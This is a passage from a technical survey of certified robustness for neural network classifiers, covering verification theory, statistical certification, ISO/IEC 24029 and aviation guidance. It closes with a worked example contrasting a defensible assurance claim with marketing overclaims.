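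Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves to test whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius. On the Mars pictures it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, so a network's result on one half was sometimes a poor predictor of its result on the other. But each half had only 50 images, and most of the Mars networks differed by just a few certificates, so chance could explain much of the weak correlation.

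The paper compares these standard deviations with the improvements, of up to 9.85 points, that 11 papers on certified robustness report, and concludes that such improvements are unconvincing without confidence intervals. The comparison is imperfect because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while many of the methods in those papers train networks to be certifiable. Their experiment shows that a retrained network may not keep its predecessor's verified robust accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the seed matters after certified training.

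Choosing the best of ten seeds is acceptable if the developers then estimate its verified robust accuracy on fresh inputs. Le and Cao object to choosing a seed after verification because it amounts to tuning on the test set.

### Certifying inputs as they arrive

A verified robust accuracy of 64% does not identify which new inputs are among the 64%. To find out, the operator needs inference-time certification.

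Mangal and colleagues prove that if such a system answers, the input is not an adversarial example. They assume that the attacker cannot change an input by more than the radius that the system checks. This assumption makes their theorem compatible with a seemingly contrary one by Cullen and colleagues, who argue that a certificate gives no information about whether somebody has attacked the input.

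Suppose the system checks an L2 radius of 0.7 for the linear classifier and receives (1, 1.5), which passes because its exact radius is 0.8. This means that no successful attack of length 0.7 or less produced the point, but the attack of length 1 from (0.4, 0.7) in the first section could have. The point and its certificate are the same whether or not that attack took place.

The limit on the attacker therefore has to come from outside the certificate. A sensor's stated accuracy can provide one for measurement errors, but an attacker who controls the whole image file usually has no such limit.

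Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker confined to the radius cannot change the answer, but add that someone may still have altered the input. This is consistent with the theorem, because Mangal and colleagues count an altered input as adversarial only if its answer differs from the original's. A certificate can show that an alteration within the radius did not change the answer, but not that the input is unaltered.

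The guarantee also covers only the inputs the system answers. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit the abstentions to make the system less useful. In the example, moving (1, 1.5) by 0.11 towards the boundary reduces its radius to 0.69, so the system abstains.

The rule for inherited radii shows how to prevent this. If a clean input has radius $R$ and an attacker moves it by $\varepsilon$, the altered input is guaranteed a radius of only $R - \varepsilon$. The altered input needs a radius of at least $\varepsilon$ to pass the check, so the clean input needs at least $2\varepsilon$. An operator who wants correct answers under attack, and not just protection from wrong ones, should therefore measure verified robust accuracy at $2\varepsilon$. This works for a complete verifier with enough time, and for the Lipschitz margin check with a single constant for the whole input space.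 Other incomplete verifiers may fail to find a proof around the altered input.

### The objection that no classifier is robust

Izza and Marques-Silva argue that local certificates cannot establish robustness at all. They call a classifier globally robust if it assigns the same class to any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then prove that no classifier with more than one class is globally robust on continuous inputs, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

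The proof uses the straight line between two inputs of different classes. The class changes somewhere on that line, and at that point an arbitrarily small step can change it. For the one-dimensional classifier from the first section, the class changes at about 0.6946. If inputs come in fixed steps, such as whole grey levels, the result still holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is at least one step.

They conclude that testing selected inputs, as VNN-COMP does, cannot show that a network is robust, and that any result declaring it robust is "necessarily incorrect". This is right if the result is about the whole network. But each VNN-COMP query concerns one input, and a weak point elsewhere doesn't affect the proof for that input. In the one-dimensional example, every input between 0.9 and 1.1 is above the threshold, so the certificate for the training point 1.0 at radius 0.1 is valid whatever the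 network outputs at 0.6946.

To show how easy it is to find such weak points, Izza and Marques-Silva put two copies of each network into Marabou, a complete verifier, and searched for two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other that receive different classes. For three of five image networks, Marabou found a pair at every L-infinity distance they tried, down to 0.001, and never took longer than 51 seconds. On the other two, it timed out after an hour. The search covers all possible inputs, including images that look like static, so it doesn't show how often realistic images lie close to the boundary.

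Izza and Marques-Silva give two answers to the argument that users care about realistic inputs. A distribution inferred from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and an unlikely input can still occur. Both are good reasons to state a verified robust accuracy as an estimate for a named source of inputs. They also object that verifiers treat every input as possible, but this is an advantage for a local certificate, because a proof that covers every input in the ball also covers the realistic ones.

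### Global robustness with abstention

A classifier can meet a weaker global requirement if it is allowed to abstain. Cullen and colleagues give the definition used for Lipschitz-based methods. Writing $\bot$ for an abstention, it requires that for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1) = \bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2) = \bot .$$

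The abstentions form a band between the classes that is too wide for a change of size $\varepsilon$ to cross. For the one-dimensional classifier and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the system can abstain on inputs from 0.6446 to 0.7446. Any two inputs assigned different classes are then more than 0.1 apart. The drawback is that the system also abstains on the training point at 0.7, which the original classifier gets right.

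A global Lipschitz constant allows conclusions about inputs that were not certified, without a covering of the input space. It limits how fast the margin can fall anywhere, so the same bound applies to every input. The system computes the margin of each input it receives and abstains if the margin is too small.

Certifying every answer at a radius of $\varepsilon/2$ is enough to meet the definition, because certified balls of different classes cannot overlap. But this protects only inputs that the system would have answered before the attack. Suppose the original input is 0.66, in the band where the system abstains, and an attacker raises it to 0.75. The system now answers with the wrong class, which the definition allows because one of the two outputs is an abstention. If the system checks the full radius of 0.1 instead, it abstains at 0.75, which is only about 0.055 from the threshold.

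In theory, abstentions need not fall on realistic inputs. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Leino showing that, for any data whose classes are far enough apart, there is a function that is robust on all realistic inputs and whose margin, divided by one global Lipschitz constant, equals the distance to the boundary. They acknowledge that this function may be hard to learn, and that approximating it takes a larger network than approximating a robust boundary alone.

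### A global guarantee from a sample

The definition with abstention covers every possible input but doesn't limit how often the system abstains. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead use a sample to bound how often a confident answer is fragile. Confidence here is the softmax value of the predicted class, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its scores. Their procedure is:

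1. Draw a large number of independent inputs.
2. For each one, record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, using a verifier or an attack.
3. For a chosen confidence level, find the smallest distance among all sampled inputs with at least that confidence.
4. Use this distance as a lower bound on the radius of new inputs with at least that confidence.

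The bound can fail for a small share of new inputs. In the more lenient of two settings, this share is below 5% for any confidence level that at least 5% of inputs reach. The whole guarantee holds with 99% probability and requires 31,635 sampled inputs. The stricter setting limits the share to 1% for any confidence level that at least 1% of inputs reach, and requires 989,534 sampled inputs.

These numbers do not depend on the size of the image or the network, because the method reduces each input to two values, its confidence and its distance. When inputs are plotted by these values, those that violate a given bound occupy one corner of the plane, where confidence is high and distance is small. The sample is large enough to include an input from every such corner that has more than a small probability, so new inputs will rarely fall in a corner that contains no sampled input.

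The large sample makes the guarantee valid for all distances and all eligible confidence levels at once. To test one distance and one confidence level fixed in advance, about 1,840 inputs without a violation would be enough for the lenient setting.

The strength of the result depends on how Blohm and colleagues measured the distances. On MNIST they used a verifier for some tests, so those distances are proven lower bounds. On CIFAR-10 they used only PGD, and a better attack might find closer adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 guarantee therefore covers how often PGD succeeds at a given distance, and the true radii of new inputs may be smaller.

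Blohm and colleagues also didn't have a million independent images, so they added Gaussian noise to a smaller set. The results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks. The 19 exceptions are about 8% of trials, more than the intended 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of them to particular splits of the data that may not have matched the test images. Without those splits, they count 5 exceptions in 180 trials, or 2.8%. The violations were small, with at most 1.7% of inputs falling below the bound when the limit was 1%.

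Their theorem for distribution shift shows how sensitive the guarantee is. It measures shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $\tau$ is the smallest corner probability that the sample is sure to hit, $q$ the minimum share of confident inputs and $\Lambda$ the total variation distance, the share of failures is below

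$$\frac{\tau + \Lambda}{q - \Lambda}.$$

In the lenient setting, $\tau$ is 0.0025 and $q$ is 0.05, so the limit is 5% without any shift. A shift of only 0.01 raises the limit to 0.0125/0.04, or about 31%. In the stricter setting, a shift of 0.005 raises the limit above 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The shift is hard to measure for images, so a user would rarely know which limit applies.

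### Regions built from activation patterns or data

A certified region can be defined by which nodes of a ReLU network are on and off, rather than as a ball around one input. The network is linear over the inputs that share an on/off pattern, and it gives the same class to all of those inputs where the margin for that class is positive. Running the network once on a new input is enough to check whether it belongs to this region.

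The small network from the section on verifiers has the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. At (1, 0.5) both nodes are on and the margin is $2b$. The same is true wherever $b$ is positive and smaller than $a$, so the class is constant on an infinite wedge. The wedge contains (3, 0.2), which is at L-infinity distance 2 from (1, 0.5), four times the certified radius of 0.5.

Running the network at (3, 0.2) would also give its class, but the region is useful because the distance to its nearest edge gives a radius for the new input. The edge $b = 0$ is 0.2 away and the edge $a = b$ is 1.4 away, so the radius is 0.2. In larger networks, every ReLU node can add an edge. A network with seven layers of 200 nodes can have 1,400 edges, and the nearest is likely to be very close to the input.

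Another option is to reuse a certified box of values at a hidden layer, as verifiers can do for neighbouring rotation angles. The box would also be valid for a new image, but Das and colleagues studied such reuse only for different changes to the same image. They explain that a box covering many queries is hard to certify because it has to include every node that can be either on or off in any of those queries, and each such node loosens the bounds. Using different images would probably make this worse.

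A developer can also define a region from labelled data by grouping nearby examples of one class, drawing a region around them, and using a verifier to prove that the network returns that class throughout. The labels provide some evidence that the answer is right as well as stable, although an unlabelled input in the region could still belong to another class. Izza and Marques-Silva mention DeepSafe, a 2018 tool that finds safe regions, but object that its guarantee is limited to those regions.

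How much that limitation matters depends on how many new inputs fall inside the regions. Developers can measure this on images not used to build the regions, deducting for sampling error as they do for verified robust accuracy. If only 2% of 10,000 such images fall inside, even large regions are of little use in operation.

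## Using certificates under ISO/IEC 24029 and aviation guidance

A developer who puts certificates in a safety file has to connect them to a requirement that an assessor recognises. For neural networks, the main candidate sources of such requirements are the ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards and several aviation documents.

These documents usually call what a local certificate proves "stability", and often use "robustness" more broadly. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics manufacturer, uses "robustness" in its certification slides to mean how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of its intended operating conditions. Under that definition, certificates for inputs well inside those conditions would be evidence for a stability requirement rather than a robustness requirement.

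The documents also differ in force. Regulations are binding, while an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Guidance explains what a regulator expects, and a draft may still change.

### Stability in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The first part of the series, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, is a technical report, so it sets no requirements and a developer cannot claim to comply with it. ISO (2023) describes it as an overview of techniques for assessing robustness, including techniques other than formal methods. A developer can use it to choose a method.

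Part 2, ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software and hardware. ISO sets out three steps:

1. Define the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviours.
2. State the requirement mathematically.
3. Apply a formal method, which produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The first step is easy to underestimate, because a model of the network in exact arithmetic misses some behaviours of a deployed system that resizes images and rounds sums.

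The requirement applies over a domain, which ISO defines as a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. For a face-recognition camera, the domain might be faces at least 40 pixels wide and high and more than 70% visible. The attributes must be clearly defined, and ISO recommends setting limits for each one in the robustness specification. The training data should represent the inputs expected in use.

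The standard's term "bounded domain" may cause confusion because it means a domain that contains a finite number of objects, such as the $256^{3n}$ possible 8-bit colour images with $n$ pixels. A continuous norm ball contains infinitely many points, so it is not bounded in this sense, even though each coordinate has limits. Stating the limits of every attribute avoids disputes over the term.

ISO describes four properties that a developer can check over a domain:

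| Property | Question | Example | Evidence from a local certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same? | A car remains "car" when the picture rotates by up to 5° | Direct, for the certified set |
| Sensitivity | How far does the output move? | A numerical estimate stays within a threshold | None from a constant class, but the same verifiers can often bound a number |
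| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most? | The wheels matter most for recognising a vehicle | None |
| Reachability | Can repeated decisions lead to a given state? | An aircraft never reaches a collision state | None without a model of the environment |

To assess stability, a developer can check whether the output stays constant over a stated domain or search for the largest domain over which it does. The stability criterion must define the input space, the output space and the expected property. It also requires knowing the expected output in advance, which here means assuming that the correct class does not change inside the ball.

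An assessor could object that local certificates do not meet this criterion. Under ISO/IEC 24029, it is meant to establish stability within a specific domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". Even a thousand certificates cover only small regions around a thousand examples and leave the rest of the operating domain unproved. However, the same standard also defines local robustness properties around individual test inputs. It describes these as more common than global properties and cautions that their guarantees don't extend to other samples.

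The two passages are compatible if the developer declares each certified ball as the domain of its own criterion, because the proof covers every input in that ball. The developer should then keep the operating domain separate in the file and use sampling to estimate how often new inputs from the operating domain would be certifiable.

ISO also allows developers to compare networks by stability if the task, domain and objective are the same. A fair comparison also requires the same verifier and time limit.

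Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 is a methodology. A developer can follow it carefully and find a counterexample for every input, so having followed it is no evidence that a network is stable. BSI, the British standards body, lists ISO's 2023 edition as current, and the ISO text also exists as a draft European standard.

### The draft on statistical methods

Part 3 covers statistical methods. The ISO (2025) draft, dated 8 December 2025, states that it may change and that readers may not refer to it as an international standard. Anyone citing part 3 should therefore check its status first.

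The draft requires developers to specify and justify the perturbations, the metrics and, where possible, the pass thresholds at the start of a project. They must test perturbations separately where they can, and also in meaningful combinations. For certificates, each combination needs a joint proof. Once the system is in use, developers must regularly collect fresh data and reapply the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

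The ISO draft also recommends statistical tests when the arithmetic or the software changes for deployment, and those tests have to account for the reordering of numerical expressions. They would catch a large loss of accuracy but could miss that a certificate no longer holds.

One method in the draft estimates the probability that a network violates a local robustness property and compares it with a critical probability set beforehand. Suppose the critical probability is one in a million, and none of three million random points in a ball changes the network's answer. The true probability is below one in a million with 95% confidence, so the network passes, but an attacker may still find an adversarial example in that ball. ISO acknowledges that these methods are "not sound", although they can explore the input space more widely than proofs.

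Another method estimates a Lipschitz constant from samples and uses it to estimate a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the answer. This bound is not guaranteed, although it looks like a certified radius, because the estimated constant may not be a true upper bound. The draft recommends using the figure only to compare models, and an assessor should not accept it as proof.

A confident (low-entropy) prediction can still have a very small radius, so the draft's suggestion that low entropy indicates higher robustness needs more caution.

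### Rules and guidance in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the rules for aircraft systems require a designer to show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. These binding rules are in subpart F of parts 23, 25, 27 and 29 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

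The roadmap is a plan that contains no criterion for local robustness or stability and treats formal methods as a subject for research. But it describes a gap that certificates could help fill. Aviation engineers normally trace each low-level requirement back to a higher one, which is impossible for thousands of learned weights. A proof that the output stays constant over a stated set of inputs connects those weights to at least one requirement that people can read.

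The FAA suggests splitting the assurance of a trained network into two steps, first the model as a mathematical function and then its implementation, which it calls "entirely traditional". Certificates belong mainly to the first step. They support claims about the implementation only if someone also shows that it preserves the certified property, including under rounding.

For now, the FAA settles criteria project by project in issue papers. An applicant who wants credit for certificates should propose the perturbation set and radius in an issue paper before running the verifier. Every updated version of the network needs a new safety assessment, including new proofs for its certificates. The roadmap scheduled position papers on specific uses for early 2026 but gave no date for more general advisory circulars.

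The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written down more of what it expects. Its first concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, was meant to give applicants early notice of possible requirements for Level 1 systems, which assist a person. EASA (2024) extended the guidance in Issue 2 to Level 2 systems, which can take decisions automatically under human oversight.

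EASA's framework has objectives for two kinds of stability, as EASA explains in its announcement of a project with Collins Aerospace:

- Stability of the trained model concerns how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. A local certificate is direct evidence for this.
- Stability of the learning algorithm concerns how much the resulting model changes when the training changes slightly. A certificate for one finished network is no evidence for this, as the spread between Le and Cao's networks shows.

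Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the first concept paper among documents that advocate formal methods as a means of compliance, both for managing the learning process and for verifying the finished model. Collins Aerospace's slides use the more careful phrase "anticipated means of compliance". An applicant still has to agree on the method with EASA.

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for individual aviation domains.

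Industry is writing its own standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop standards for aircraft and their equipment, are preparing a joint document with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes Draft 7. Three limits on its first issue affect the use of certificates:

- **Severity.** Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft applies only up to level C, so good certificates would not bring a level A function within its scope.
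- **Learning.** It covers only supervised networks that don't adapt in service. A certificate also needs fixed weights, so this limit suits it well.
- **Security.** Information security is out of scope. A proof about sensor error fits the document, but an argument about deliberate attacks needs a different basis.

The draft treats the models and the data processing they require as a single "machine learning constituent" for assurance. A certificate that starts at the network's input array therefore covers only part of that constituent unless the developer includes the preprocessing in the proof. The draft also deals with formal methods, a subject of EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* video series.

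SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE (2025) opened its own consultation that August, when publication was planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Published | Information only |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Published | Voluntary standard |
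| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft dated 8 December 2025 | None as a draft |
| US aircraft system rules, subpart F | In force | Binding |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published July 2024 | Plan |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published 6 March 2024, with Issue 3 planned in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* | Guidance ahead of rules |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Published for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) | None until adopted |
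| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | None as a draft |

An approval file that relies on robustness certificates also needs evidence about the data, accuracy on new inputs, the training process and the wider system. EASA's research project on approving machine-learning applications had three technical subjects: representative data, guarantees of generalisation (good performance on inputs outside the training data), and the robustness of the model and the learning algorithm. NASA (2024) likewise sets out a collection of evidence for learned components in aircraft.

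### The ForMuLA case

The most developed public example in aviation guidance is EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023). It applies formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment, so that mechanics can replace a part before it fails. *ForMuLA* was a research partnership, and its publication was not a product approval.

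A related conference paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), describes the estimator as a deep convolutional network for mechanical equipment and turns requirements such as stability and monotonicity into formal properties. As with the glider controller, the property has to limit how far a numerical output can move. If $f(x)$ is the estimated life and $s_i$ the allowed change in input $i$, a suitable stability property is

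$$|x'_i - x_i| \le s_i \text{ for every } i \;\Longrightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. In ISO's vocabulary, this property is closer to sensitivity than to stability. Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in only one direction when a given input rises. For example, more vibration should never increase the estimated life of a bearing.

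A much simpler estimator shows how the two properties work together. Suppose vibration $v$ is in millimetres per second, temperature $t$ is in degrees Celsius, and the estimated life in hours is

$$f(v, t) = 500 - 40v - 2t.$$

At $v = 3$ and $t = 60$, the estimate is 260 hours. If the vibration changes by at most 0.1 and the temperature by at most 0.5, the estimate changes by at most $40 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 5$ hours. A stability requirement therefore holds with $\delta = 6$ but fails with $\delta = 4$. The reading (2.9, 59.5) is a counterexample for $\delta = 4$ because its estimate is 265 hours.

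The estimate falls whenever either input rises, so it is monotonic everywhere. Its highest value in the box must therefore be at the corner where both inputs are lowest, and its lowest value at the opposite corner. Two runs, one at each of these corners, give 265 and 255 hours and are enough to check stability. Apart from rounding error, the same method works for a deep network once a verifier has proved that the network is monotonic in every input over the box.

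Neither property shows that the estimate is right, since an estimator that always returned 260 hours would have both. Overestimating a part's life is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, so a safety requirement could set a tighter limit on increases in the estimate than on decreases.

The conference paper reduces the verification of global properties to a representative set so that existing tools can handle it efficiently. The proofs cover only the cases in that set, so a conclusion about every possible input is only as strong as the argument that the set represents them all. An assessor should ask for that argument separately.

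EASA and Collins Aerospace acknowledge that formal tools need further development before they can handle machine-learning applications more widely, and they list high-dimensional models as future work. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. An estimator that reads ten sensors at 30 points in time has 300 inputs, and splitting each input's range in half creates $2^{300}$ regions, or about $10^{90}$.

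Verification can cover the whole input space of a network with only a few bounded inputs. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace presents a method for networks that approximate a function over such a space. The method divides the space into regions and uses formal verification to check that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. Dividing each of three inputs into 50 intervals produces 125,000 regions.

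Such a proof would establish accuracy as well as stability, but it needs information about the correct function $g$. One way to supply it is to know $g$ at the centre $c$ of each region and a limit $K$ on how fast $g$ changes. If every point in the region is within $r$ of $c$, then $g$ differs from $g(c)$ by at most $Kr$. To keep the error below $\tau$, it is enough to prove that

$$|f(x) - g(c)| < \tau - Kr$$

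throughout the region. With $\tau = 10$ hours, $K = 40$ hours per unit of distance and $r = 0.1$, the network has to stay within 6 hours of the known value. The method does not extend to images, for which nobody has a suitable formula for $g$.

### A claim that an assessor could accept

Suppose a manufacturer has a small network that classifies bearings as "serviceable" or "inspect" from three sensor readings. The correct status comes from dismantling the bearing, so measurement error cannot change it. The figures in this claim are invented:

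> Version 3.2 of the bearing classifier, identified by the checksum of its compiled program, takes vibration from 0 to 15 mm/s, temperature from −20 to 120 °C and shaft speed from 5,000 to 7,000 rpm. The manufacturer tested it on 2,000 records, each from a different bearing drawn at random from the 2025 fleet and not used in training. For 1,840 records (92%), the answer matches the inspection result and is proved to stay the same for every reading within ±0.2 mm/s, ±1 °C and ±10 rpm. These widths are twice the sensors' stated tolerances, because two readings of one bearing can err in opposite directions. If each change is divided by its width, the set is an L-infinity ball of radius 1. The proofs come from version 1.4 of an interval verifier, which follows the deployed program's fixed order of operations in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds every bound outward. The proofs have no sampling error.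 With 99% confidence, the classifier is correct and stable in this sense for at least 88.6% of bearings from the same source. Of the other 160 records, 40 have a wrong answer, 90 have a counterexample and 30 are unresolved. The claim does not cover failed or drifting sensors, deliberate changes beyond the stated widths, other bearing types, or any retrained or recompiled version.

The 88.6% comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which deducts 3.4 percentage points for a sample of 2,000. A marketing department might shorten the claim as follows:

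> Formal verification under ISO/IEC 24029-2 and EASA guidance proves that our bearing classifier is 92% robust to sensor errors and attacks.

Almost every phrase in the short version goes beyond the evidence:

| Overclaim | Problem | What the acceptable claim gives instead |
|---|---|---|
| "under ISO/IEC 24029-2 and EASA guidance" | Suggests approval, although the first is a methodology and the second is guidance | The verifier and its assumptions, with no suggestion of approval |
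| "proves ... 92%" | Presents a share measured on a sample as a proven property of the classifier | 1,840 individual proofs, and a separate estimate for other bearings with its confidence level |
| "our bearing classifier" | Could mean any version, including one compiled differently | The version, the checksum and the arithmetic |
| "robust" | Gives no size of change, and a stable answer may be wrong | Widths in physical units, and answers checked by inspection |
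| "sensor errors" | Includes broken and drifting sensors | Errors within the stated tolerances |
| "attacks" | An attacker may change a reading by more than the certified width | An explicit exclusion |

The overclaim also omits the 160 records without a certificate for a correct answer. An assessor needs to see the 30 unresolved cases separately from the 90 counterexamples.

If the manufacturer had used randomized smoothing, it would also have to include in the claim the noise distribution and $\sigma$, the number of noisy copies, and the error probability for each certificate and for the whole file. It would have to state in the claim that the certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, and confirm that the deployed system takes the same kind of vote over noisy copies.
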